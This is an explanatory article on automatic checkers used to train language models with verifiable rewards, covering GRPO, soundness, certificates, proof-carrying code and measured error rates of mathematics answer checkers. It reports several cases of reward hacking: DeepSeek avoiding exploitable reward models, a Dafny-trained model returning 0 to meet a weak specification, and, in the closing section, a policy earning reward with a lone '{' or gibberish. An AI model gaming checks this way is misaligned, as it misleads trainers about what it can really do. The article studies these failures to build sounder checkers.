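# Automatic checkers for training AI: which tasks have cheap, sound ones, and how formalisation and generated tests extend them

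## How an automatic checker trains a model, and what makes one sound

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a program can check. The model attempts a task several times, the program accepts or rejects each attempt, and training then makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. The program might compare the final number with an answer key for a mathematics problem, or run the code against tests for a programming exercise. The program is called a checker, or a "verifier" in much of the literature, and the model that produces the attempts is called the policy.

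A checker has to take little compute to run, because a training run calls it a great many times. It also has to be sound, meaning it never accepts a wrong result, because nothing else in training distinguishes right attempts from wrong ones. Few kinds of task have a checker with both properties.

### Where the method came from

RLVR grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a second neural network, the reward model, supplies the reward by predicting what human raters would prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how developers build a reward model. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In one example, a rater compared two models' answers to the question of who is president of South Africa. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and the rater preferred the other's answer, which was Cyril Ramaphosa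 with a note that the office can change hands. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and developers fit it on the assumption that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Because the formula uses only differences between scores, the scores rank answers to a prompt, but no particular score separates right answers from wrong ones.

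The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open recipe for training language models. The recipe keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function that gives 10 points for a correct response and none otherwise. *Tulu 3* acknowledges that other groups had already trained models with rewards based on matching mathematics answers or running code. It applied the method to about 30,000 prompts in two domains, mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints, and left more complex checkers to later work. The gains were modest, with the 8-billion-parameter model rising from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and its average over all benchmarks barely changing.

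Training with automatic checkers became widespread after *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its researchers took a base model, skipped the usual stage of imitating human demonstrations, and trained it with rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The researchers did not use neural reward models in this training because they had seen models in training exploit them in large runs (reward hacking), and because retraining reward models takes computing power.

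### The training loop

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced a year earlier using a learned reward model. When a checker replaces the reward model, one training step works as follows.

1. The training program draws a batch of tasks. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero the batch held 32 questions.
2. The policy writes a group of attempts at each task, 16 per question in the same run, or 512 attempts a step.
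3. The checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. (DeepSeek-R1-Zero could also earn a reward for laying out its response in the required format.)
4. The program compares each reward with the average of its group, which yields a number called the advantage.
5. The program adjusts the policy so that every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt with a positive advantage becomes more likely in that context, and every token in an attempt with a negative advantage less likely.

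The run lasted 10,400 steps, which comes to about 5.3 million attempts to check. The advantage in step 4 is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

G is the number of attempts in the group, r_i is the reward of attempt i, mean is the average of the group's rewards, and std is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread.

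Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If only one attempt passes, its advantage is about 3.87. If all pass or all fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns only from tasks that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Some later versions of the algorithm discard groups whose rewards are all the same.

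Two restraints keep a single step from changing the policy too much. The algorithm clips the update once a token's probability has changed by more than a set ratio since the policy wrote the attempt, and a penalty grows as the policy drifts from a fixed reference model. The older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains another network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the reward, whereas GRPO uses the group average. RLVR can use either algorithm, and *Tulu 3* used PPO.

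The formula doesn't use the content of an attempt, so a wrong attempt that the checker accepts receives the same push as a right one. If it is the only accepted attempt in a group of 16, it receives the largest push possible. Gupta and Joshi (2026) make the general point in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts. How much harm this does depends largely on whether the policy can learn to produce the error reliably.

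### Soundness, completeness and error rates

A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong result and complete if it never rejects a right one. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

Real checkers usually fall short of both, and two rates measure by how much. The false positive rate is the share of wrong results that the checker accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of right results that it rejects. People easily misread a false positive rate of 5% as meaning that 5% of accepted results are wrong. The share of accepted results that are wrong is a different quantity and can be far larger.

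Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, measured both rates by feeding deliberately awkward responses to existing software, including math-verify, an open-source checker for mathematical answers. Math-verify accepted all 40 right responses and 10 of the 60 wrong ones, a false negative rate of zero and a false positive rate of 17%. All ten wrongly accepted responses contained the correct value somewhere in the prose but lacked the clearly marked final answer that Ray's standard required. A stricter checker, which used the algebra library SymPy, accepted none of the ten, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for math-verify. A checker this strict can reject right answers written in unusual formats.

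A rate of zero can also mean very little. Ray gave 80 faulty tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to other software) to jsonschema, a library that validates structured data, and it accepted none because it had failed to parse any of them.

Even when a test is informative, finding no false positives doesn't prove that a checker is sound, because a sound checker must reject every possible wrong result. The SymPy checker accepted none of 60 wrong responses. If those 60 had been a random sample, a checker with a true false positive rate of 5% would still have had nearly a 5% chance of accepting none. Testing can show that a checker is unsound, but confidence that it is sound has to come mostly from how it works. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) treats proof checkers, which accept a proof only if every step follows by fixed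 rules, as free of false positives. It classes unit tests (small programs that run code on chosen inputs) and language models that act as judges as imperfect.

### Why soundness matters most on hard tasks

Suppose 5% of a policy's attempts at a task are right, and the checker accepts every right attempt but only 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts all 50 right ones and, on average, 47.5 of the 950 wrong ones. About 49% of the attempts that earn a reward are therefore wrong (47.5 / 97.5).

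The same checker looks very different on easier and harder tasks:

| Attempts that are right | Right attempts accepted, per 1,000 | Wrong attempts accepted, per 1,000 | Wrong share of accepted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 17% |
| 5% | 50 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 1% | 10 | 49.5 | 83% |

False negatives affect this mixture much less than false positives do. If the checker in the 5% case also rejected a fifth of the right attempts, the wrong share would rise from 49% to 54%. Reducing the wrong share to 5% would require cutting the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.3%. Policies have the most to learn from hard tasks, which also need the most accurate checkers.

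Drawing more attempts does not help, because right and wrong attempts that pass accumulate in the same proportion. Stroebl and colleagues studied models that keep trying until a program passes its tests. They took programs that passed the tests in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and ran them through a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models had a larger share of passing programs that were wrong, and for some models that share was so large that even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. In mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic with manual marking and found that false positives were more common on harder benchmarks.

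The example simplifies by holding the false positive rate at 5% throughout. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a stronger model's wrong outputs pass a fixed check more often. This is consistent with the HumanEval result, because the two findings concern different quantities. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so a smaller share of its accepted attempts is wrong, but each mistake is more likely to pass, presumably because it looks more like a right answer. The paper recommends measuring a checker's error rates again whenever the model changes, which in RLVR happens at every step.

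### The specification and what the designer wanted

A checker judges results against a specification, a precise statement of what counts as a right result. It can be sound against that specification and still reward work that nobody wanted.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write programs in Dafny, a language whose tools try to prove that a program meets stated conditions on every permitted input. One task, "Cowbell Packing", described a packing problem in ordinary language, but its formal condition required only that the returned number be at least zero. The trained model submitted a program that returns 0 whatever the input. Dafny correctly accepted the program because it met the written specification, but the result was a false positive for the intended task.

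A second task from the same run, "Farm-area", had the opposite fault. Its specification defined a helper function that computed the required answer, and the policy wrote a one-line program that called the helper. The output was correct, but the designer had wanted the policy to work out the calculation itself. The thesis states that a program verified by Dafny satisfies the specification it was given, but may not satisfy the one the designer intended.

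A better prover would change neither outcome. Somebody has to rewrite the specification rather than repair the checker, which is why Gupta and Joshi keep the two kinds of error apart. They also point out that the intended standard is a choice. A correct answer to a mathematics problem reached through faulty reasoning is a right result if only the final answer counts, but a false positive if the reasoning counts too. To interpret a published error rate, readers therefore need to know which standard the researchers used.

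### Coverage

Checker coverage has three levels: which domains have checkers, which tasks within a domain have them, and which errors within a task they catch.

When training the full DeepSeek-R1 model, the successor to R1-Zero, the researchers had rules for scoring responses only in mathematics, code and logic. For general requests, where a good response should be helpful and harmless, they fell back on learned reward models, one of which they trained on 66,000 pairs of responses. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that they used these models' rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use seemed to lead to reward hacking.

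Mathematics counts as a domain with automatic checkers, but a program that checks only final answers can't grade many mathematical tasks. It can grade "Find the sum of the real solutions" by comparing the answer with a key, but "Prove that there are infinitely many primes" has no final value to compare.

HumanEval shows that a benchmark can have a checker for every task and still miss errors. Each exercise comes with tests, but these accept some programs that the larger hidden suite rejects, typically because none of the original inputs trigger the failure. Adding tests to the existing exercises would catch more of these errors, while adding exercises with tests of the same quality would only cover more tasks.

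## Tasks that come with a cheap and sound check

Some answers take far less work to check than to find. In 1876 the French mathematician Édouard Lucas showed that 2^67 − 1 is not a prime number, but he could not find its factors. The American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented them in 1903, after work that he later put at "three years of Sundays":

$$2^{67} - 1 = 147{,}573{,}952{,}589{,}676{,}412{,}927 = 193{,}707{,}721 \times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287$$

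Anyone can check Cole's factorisation of 2^67 − 1 with one multiplication, which he did by hand in front of his audience. The check needs no answer key, and it is sound because any two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 2^67 − 1 are factors of it. If the task asked for prime factors, the checker would also have to test that each factor is prime, since otherwise 4 × 15 would pass as an answer for 60.

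The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this gap between solving and checking "asymmetry of verification" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Some tasks lack it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. A new diet can be proposed in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

### Certificates and the class NP

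Cole's factors are a certificate that 2^67 − 1 is not prime, meaning extra evidence that makes the answer quick to check. A type of yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if there is a checker V such that the answer for an input x is yes exactly when V accepts the pair (x, w) for some certificate w. The length of w and the running time of V may grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of x. V is sound because it accepts no certificate when the answer is no, and every yes has a certificate that it accepts.

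The standard example is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. For the formula "(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)", the values x = true, y = false, z = true are a certificate. A formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 possible assignments, but checking one takes a single pass through the formula.

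A "no" is harder to certify, because one failed assignment doesn't show that all the others fail. SAT solvers instead supply a step-by-step proof that no assignment works. Each step is easy to check, but *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* notes that nobody can guarantee the proof will be short. Optimisation has the same difficulty. In an example from Scientific American, an author on a book tour can easily confirm that a proposed route visits every city within budget, but nobody knows a general way to give a short certificate that no cheaper route exists.

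Some yes-or-no questions have a short proof, called a certificate, for either answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of whether a network's points can be coloured with two colours so that every link joins points of different colours. A valid colouring proves that they can, and a loop with an odd number of links proves that they can't, because the colours would have to alternate around the loop and would clash where it closes. McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 algorithms that produce a certificate with every output.

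According to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP*, nobody has proved that any question with quickly checkable answers is hard to solve. The apparent gap between solving and checking might reflect only the methods people have found so far. Training requires only that, in practice, checking an answer takes much less computation than the current policy needs to find one.

### What a certificate has to rule out

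A checker for a sorting program can miss an error that a certificate would expose. Given the input (30, 10, 20), a checker that tests only whether the output is in ascending order would accept both the correct output, (10, 20, 30), and an incorrect one, (10, 10, 10). It must also check that the output contains the same items as the input, which *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* describes as essentially as hard as sorting.

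The sorting program can make its output easier to check by also reporting each item's position in the input. If it sorts (30, 10, 20) into (10, 20, 30), it reports the positions (2, 3, 1). The checker confirms that the output is in order, looks up each position to confirm the item, and marks the position as used to catch repeats. The output (10, 10, 10) would need the positions (2, 2, 2), which the checker rejects at the second entry. The work grows only in proportion to the length of the list.

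This certificate depends only on the definition of sorting, so one checker works for every sorting program. The checker can also be short enough for a person to prove it correct, even if the program it checks is long and unreliable. RLVR likewise needs a trustworthy checker, because nobody can guarantee that the policy's attempts are correct.

### Checks that use randomness

A checker can do much less work if a tiny, known chance of error is acceptable. Suppose a policy outputs C as the product of two n × n matrices A and B. Recomputing the product by the usual method takes about n³ multiplications. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a faster check. The checker draws a random vector r whose entries are 0 or 1, computes A(Br) and Cr, and accepts if the two are equal. Each round needs only three matrix-vector products, each taking about n² operations.

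If C is right, the two results always agree. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has at least one entry that is not zero, say in row i and column j. The i-th entry of Dr is then

$$(Dr)_i = D_{ij}\, r_j + \sum_{m \neq j} D_{im}\, r_m$$

At most one of the two values of r_j makes this sum zero, whatever the other entries of r are. A wrong C therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and k independent rounds with probability at most 2^(−k). For matrices with 1,000 rows, 20 rounds take about 60 million operations, compared with a billion multiplications for the full product. The chance of accepting a wrong C after 20 rounds is below one in a million.

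The bound holds for every wrong matrix, however the policy produced it, provided the checker draws r after the policy has submitted C. If the checker used the same r every time, the policy could learn to write wrong matrices that pass. Larger training runs should use more rounds. Over 5.3 million checks, as many as in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, a checker using 20 rounds could accept about five wrong products on average. With 40 rounds, it would be very unlikely to accept even one.

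*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) presents a more general method, which checks a program's output by running the program on related inputs. For example, a program might decide whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points. If it reports that they differ, the checker secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles its labels and runs the program on the shuffled copy and the first network. A correct program always reports a match if the copy came from the first network and a difference if it came from the second. If the original report was wrong and the networks are the same, the copy doesn't reveal which one it came from, so the program gives the expected answer only half the time. The chance of missing the error again falls to 2^(−k) after k repetitions.

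Blum and Kannan's method can check programs that produce no certificates, which is how McConnell and colleagues distinguish it from their own work. However, each check requires several more runs of the program, and a program that is right about the original input can fail because it is wrong about a related one.

### The limit on checking programs

Each check above concerns a single output. A policy that writes software has a harder task, because its program has to work on every permitted input. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, rules out a general checker for this. No procedure can decide correctly for every program whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

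No procedure can always decide whether a program sorts every list, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem, the question of whether a program ever stops. Given any program P and input x, we can write a new program that runs P on x and then, if P finishes, sorts its own input. The new program sorts every list if P stops on x, and returns nothing if P runs forever. We could therefore use the procedure to find out whether P stops on x, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do that for all programs.

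Any checker for such a property must therefore accept some incorrect programs, reject some correct ones or fail to return a verdict. Unit tests can accept incorrect programs because they try only some inputs. Checkers that require a proof reject correct programs that come without one. The theorem doesn't rule out proving a particular program correct.

*Program Correctness through Self-Certification* describes a compiler optimisation of 1,000 lines whose proof of correctness ran to 10,000 lines and took an expert more than a year. Certifying a single run can take much less work. *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) shows that, under certain mathematical assumptions, every computation has a short certificate that it was correct. But a certificate that a program ran as written doesn't show that it was the right program to run.

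### Proof-carrying code

Proof-carrying code works within Rice's limit by requiring whoever supplies a program to supply a proof too. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* describes a four-step procedure for a computer that must decide whether to run machine code from an untrusted source.

1. The receiver publishes formal safety rules, which state what the code may do and what must hold when it starts and finishes. (Necula calls these rules a "safety policy", a term unrelated to the policy in RLVR.)
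2. The producer writes the code, attaches to each loop a condition that stays true on every pass, and proves that the code obeys the rules.
3. The receiver computes a logical formula from the code and the attached conditions. If the formula is true, the code obeys the rules.
4. The receiver checks that the supplied proof establishes this formula, and then runs the code without further safety checks.

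The receiver only has to confirm that each step of the proof it is given is valid, which a simple program can do for any proof. If somebody alters the code or the proof on the way, the check usually fails, and if it still succeeds, the altered code is safe too. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996), checking the proofs for small programs that filter network traffic took 1 to 3 milliseconds, once per program. The main practical difficulty was producing the proofs.

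"Safe" here means only that the code obeys the published rules. One of Necula's examples is a function that adds up the integers in a list. The rules require it to read only permitted memory and to return an integer, so a function that always returned 0 would also satisfy them. That would be the same kind of error as the Dafny program that returned 0 for "Cowbell Packing". A stronger specification could require the correct sum, but the producer would then have to prove more.

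### Checks with and without a stored answer

A program can check an attempt at factoring or SAT using only the task and the attempt. For a competition mathematics problem, it usually also needs a stored answer, which Kim calls "privileged information" in *Rethinking Verifiability*. Kim argues that a program cannot check an answer to such a problem without it, but there are exceptions. For example, a program can check a proposed root by substituting it into the equation. Substitution doesn't show whether a solver has found all the roots, though, which matters if the problem asks for their sum.

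A stored answer makes a task easy to check because somebody has done the work in advance. Even the sum of two 900-digit numbers is quick to check against a stored total. Wei recommends this kind of preparation and gives answer keys and test cases as examples. This work is needed only once, because training can reuse the answer for every attempt at the task.

A checker that compares answers with a stored key can be no more accurate than the key, and unsolved problems usually have no key. It also can't help a model with a new task after training, when no key is available. A certificate can still be checked then, because the solver can produce it along with the answer.

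AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly generates candidate solutions and keeps the best, depends on checks that need no stored answer. One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. A program can confirm that the 11 hexagons fit without overlapping and measure the outer one, so it can detect a new record even if the best possible answer is unknown.

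### The main domains

The table compares kinds of task that commonly have automatic checkers. In the fourth column, "sound" means sound relative to the standard named there, which may be narrower than what the designer wanted.

| Domain | What the checker examines | Rough cost | Is acceptance sound? | What goes unchecked | Stored answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short mathematical answers | Whether the final answer equals the key | One comparison, sometimes with algebra | Against the key, if the program reads and compares answers correctly | The reasoning; errors in the key | Usually |
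| Formal proofs | Whether every step follows from fixed rules | Often seconds, more for long proofs | Against the formal statement, if the kernel (the part that decides validity) is correct | Whether the statement means what its author intended | No |
| Program tests | Outputs on chosen inputs | One run per test | Only for the inputs tested | All other inputs; often speed and security | Usually, as expected outputs |
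| Constraint puzzles, such as Sudoku | Every rule and given clue | One pass over the grid | Against the rules and clues | Whether other solutions exist | No |
| Board games | Legal moves and the final result | One full game per result | Against the rules of the game | Whether each move was good; the strength of the opponent | No |
| Database queries | Whether the returned rows match those of a reference query | One or two queries | Only for the database used | Results on other data | Usually |
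| Format instructions | Features such as word count or a required phrase | One pass over the text | Against the rule as coded | Truth, relevance and style | No |
| Software state after an agent's actions | Selected files, records or settings | Setting up and running the software, often minutes | Only for the items inspected | Side effects elsewhere; how the agent got there | Usually, as a target state |
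| Simulators | The simulated outcome | Milliseconds to days | Against the simulator's model, within numerical error | Differences between the model and the physical world | No |
| Optimisation scores | Whether a solution is allowed, and its score | One evaluation, cheap or expensive | Against the scoring formula | Whether a better solution exists | No |

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, rank checks in eight tiers by how sound they are and how hard they are to exploit. Formal proof checkers rank highest, followed by executable tests, then simulators and physical measurements. A model's judgement of its own work ranks lowest. Most of the AI research agents in their survey rely on the lower tiers.

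The type of check doesn't settle how sound it is, though the order is a useful guide. A Sudoku checker and the tests of a sorting program both work by running code, but the Sudoku checker is fully sound because it can examine every constraint, while the tests cover only a few of the possible inputs. Physical measurements also need interpretation. Ding and colleagues cite A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported making dozens of inorganic compounds but whose way of identifying them was later questioned.

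### Wei's "verifier's law"

Wei turns the gap between solving and checking into a prediction about AI, which he calls "verifier's law". It holds that training AI on a task gets easier in proportion to the task's verifiability, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
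2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check corresponds as closely as possible to the quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: the check makes it easy to rank many solutions to one problem.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also observes that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The benchmark record therefore contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison, so we can't tell from it how much of the progress was due to verifiability.

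The claim about training is also much weaker than the claim that AI will solve these tasks. Factoring very large numbers has the first four properties, yet widely used encryption depends on nobody having a practical way to do it. A quick check lets trainers reward a correct factor, but it doesn't help anyone find one. Wei could reply that the law covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". If that means possible in principle, factoring qualifies, because trying every divisor would eventually work. If it means possible with realistic resources, often nobody can tell whether the law applies to a task until someone has solved it.

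Factoring lacks the fifth property, a continuous reward, because a guess close to a true factor gets the same reward as any other wrong guess. Wei accepts that most benchmarks lack it too, and suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples. The average is informative only once some attempts succeed. If a policy succeeds once in a billion attempts, a run of 5.3 million attempts has about a 0.5% chance of at least one success, and GRPO provides no training signal from a group in which every attempt fails. Training can start with easier tasks. The designer can also reward partial progress, but the checker must then identify progress correctly.

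Wei's narrower prediction is that, within a few years, AI will solve every solvable problem that has all five properties. A search guided by a score that ranks solutions can still get stuck at a good solution that every small change makes worse. "Solved" also has two meanings. AlphaEvolve is used to find one good answer to one problem, whereas RLVR is meant to produce a policy that can handle problems it has not seen. Finding one good answer doesn't show that a model has learned a general skill.

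Speed is one of Wei's conditions, so slow feedback limits the law's reach more than it refutes it. Running checks in parallel can make up for some slowness. If each of 5.3 million checks took ten minutes, one machine would need about 100 years to run them, but 1,000 machines would need only 37 days. Parallel machines can't remove the wait between one training step and the next, though. If each check took a day, the 10,400 steps of the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run would take more than 28 years, and far longer if each check were a diet trial.

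Wei's list also leaves out soundness. Low noise requires the check's results to correspond closely to solution quality, but results that do so on ordinary attempts can stop doing so in training. For example, a checker that tests only for ascending order might catch most ordinary faulty sorting programs, because most of their outputs leave some items out of order. A policy trained against it could learn to always return (10, 10, 10) and receive full reward.

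## Checking final answers against an answer key

RLVR on mathematics mostly relies on programs that compare the policy's final answer with a stored one. This is tricky because the program must first find the answer in a page of reasoning, and there are many ways to write the same number.

### From a response to a verdict

An answer checker works in three steps.

1. Extraction: the checker finds the final answer in the response. Training prompts usually tell the policy to put it inside a marker, such as the command `\boxed{}` in LaTeX, the standard notation for typesetting mathematics. Without a marker the checker has to guess. A rule that takes the last number would extract 40 from "so 15 of the 40 seats are empty".
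2. Normalisation: the checker removes differences that don't matter, such as spaces and dollar signs, and rewrites common variants in one form.
3. Comparison: the checker compares the result with the key as text, as a number or as algebra.

Suppose the key is 1/2. A text comparison rejects both 0.5 and `\frac{1}{2}`, the LaTeX for the same fraction, because the characters differ. A normalisation rule that turns `\frac{a}{b}` into a/b makes the LaTeX answer match, but not 0.5. A numerical comparison accepts all three if it can read the LaTeX. It can't compare formulas containing letters, such as (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1, so some checkers pass these to an algebra library, which subtracts one from the other and tests whether the difference simplifies to zero.

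Numerical comparison also needs a tolerance, because policies cut decimals short, writing 0.33333 for 1/3. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a checker that accepts any number within one part in 10,000 of the key. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the key was below 10,000, but accepted all of them when the key was 10,000 or more, because an error of one is then within the tolerance. A policy that miscounts by one would get full reward on problems with keys that large.

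Gupta and Joshi report that changing only the method for extracting a model's final answer can shift scores on MATH, a standard benchmark, by up to 10 points.

### How often checkers reject right answers

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers on models' answers to problems from four mathematics training sets. GPT-4o labelled whether each answer matched the key, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. They report each checker's precision, the share of the answers it accepts that are right, and its recall, the share of right answers it accepts, which is one minus the false negative rate.

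On mathematics, precision was at least 0.99 for every checker on every set. Recall was lower, and it fell sharply on a set of general science questions that includes physics and finance:

| Checker | Average recall, four mathematics sets | Recall, hardest of the four | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl (mainly text matching) | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
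| Math-verify | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The wrongly rejected answers included 45° where the key had π/4, and n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 where the key had C_n^4, a symbol for the same quantity. Recall was also lower on answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex problems that only those models can solve and that rules misjudge. The high precision is partly due to the test, and would be lower for a policy that is usually wrong.

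Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had two language models regrade 226,000 responses that Prime Verifier, a widely used checker, had marked wrong. Both models judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) to be right, and a manual review of 200 of these found only one mistake. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary words in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

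The 38.5% is the share of Prime Verifier's rejected responses that were correct. The abstract of *TinyV* presents it as a share of all responses, which the paper's counts don't support. Xu and colleagues drew four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, about a million in total. If Prime Verifier accepted most of the responses not counted as rejections, it rejected roughly a tenth of all correct responses, which is close to the rates Huang and colleagues measured.

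Wrongly rejecting even a tenth of right answers can hurt training on hard problems, where right attempts are rare. Early in one training run, Prime Verifier marked all eight attempts wrong on half of the problems. When language models regraded the attempts, that share fell to 35%. The checker therefore probably rejected every right attempt on about 15% of the problems, leaving the policy with no training signal from them.

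Xin measured these errors without using a human or model as referee. Xin rewrote 4,990 known answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break, so any rejection must be an error. Math-verify accepted 53.8% of the rewrites when set to read plain expressions and 79.9% with its default LaTeX setting. A checker that tries text, numeric and algebraic comparison in turn accepted 87.3%, and a text normaliser from the DeepSeekMath project accepted 95.2%.

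Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures under math-verify's default setting, which suggests that much of the problem is easy to fix. For example, both math-verify settings accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected it when a full stop followed.

Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle. The text normaliser, for instance, is not meant to handle unreduced fractions such as 2/4, and it rejected every one. Over all 31,266 rewrites, its acceptance rate falls to about 87% and that of the plain math-verify setting to about 42%. Xin's choice is fair to the software's designers, but a policy loses its reward when a correct answer is rejected, whether or not the checker was meant to handle that form.

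These percentages don't predict how many right answers a checker will reject during a training run, because real policies don't produce each kind of rewrite equally often.

### Errors in the answer key

If the key is wrong, even a checker that compares answers perfectly will reject the right answer and reward the key's wrong answer on every attempt at the task. A key can also be incomplete. If the task is to solve x² = 9 and the key lists only 3, the checker rejects the full answer, 3 and −3.

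Good measurements of how often answer keys are wrong are scarce. Xu and colleagues found three wrong keys while validating their labels, but they did not estimate a rate. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and Kang tried to build a set of wrong labels from model answers that a checker had rejected, but 16.4% of those labels were right, because the key was incomplete or the comparison had failed. The figure therefore mixes key errors with checker errors, and it covers only rejected answers. In a sample of tasks that ask for a database query, 62% had annotation errors.

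Trainers who know a checker's error rates can adjust the training update to correct for them. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, this correction failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that only rechecking the labels helped.

### What the final answer leaves out

A policy asked to simplify 16/64 might cancel the two sixes and answer 1/4. The checker accepts this correct answer despite the invalid method because it compares only final answers. Designers often deliberately ignore the method. In *CoSineVerifier* (2025), which concerns scientific questions, a grading prompt instructs the model comparing the answers to ignore reasoning errors and to accept 16 where the key has 16 km.

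Huang and colleagues' labels follow the same standard, so correct answers reached by bad reasoning don't lower the precision of 0.99. Checking the reasoning fully would take something like a formal proof of the answer, which first requires a formal statement of the problem.

Training on many different problems gives some protection against invalid shortcuts. Cancelling a shared digit works for only a handful of two-digit fractions, so a policy that relied on it would fail on almost all others. The protection is much weaker against shortcuts that usually work, such as trying a few small cases and assuming the pattern continues.

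### Turning open questions into short ones

Trainers can make more tasks checkable against an answer key by rewriting them. They might turn "Prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n" into "What is the remainder when n² + n is divided by 2?", with 0 as the key. This makes the task checkable by removing the proof, which was the hard part. A policy can now answer correctly by trying n = 1, 2 and 3 and finding a remainder of 0 each time.

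Multiple-choice answers are even easier to check, since the checker only has to read a letter, but guesses are far more likely to be rewarded. With four options, an average of 4 in every 16 pure guesses will pass, and each of those 4 would receive the advantage of about 1.73 worked out earlier. Lucky guesses don't consistently reinforce any particular line of reasoning, so their effects largely cancel over many questions, but they still add noise. A policy can also learn to eliminate implausible options instead of solving the problem.

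Benchmark designers often choose questions whose answers are easy to check. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) notes that FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, includes only problems whose answers are numbers or objects that the algebra library SymPy can represent. This restriction makes checking more reliable but narrows what the benchmark can test.

### Models that compare answers

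A language model can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle without a hand-written rule. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted and compared answers on a set of olympiad problems, and its verdicts were nearly identical to those of human graders. Training needs far more verdicts than a benchmark does, so trainers usually use smaller models.

Huang and colleagues kept the rule-based checker and sent only the answers it rejected to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. This can recover right answers that the rules missed, but any wrong answer the model accepts is a new false positive. A policy trained this way averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% using rules alone, and training took about 26% longer. The *TinyV* checker works in the same way. Gupta and Joshi put its benefit at 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time per step, but TinyV's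 false positive rate is unreported.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned their small model to compare answers better. On the answers that the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73, but it was a worse checker for training. After about 450 training iterations, the policy learned to earn reward by answering with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. Its reward rose sharply while its accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o, fell. These were exploitable false positives, meaning errors that the policy can learn to trigger, and the accuracy test had not revealed them.

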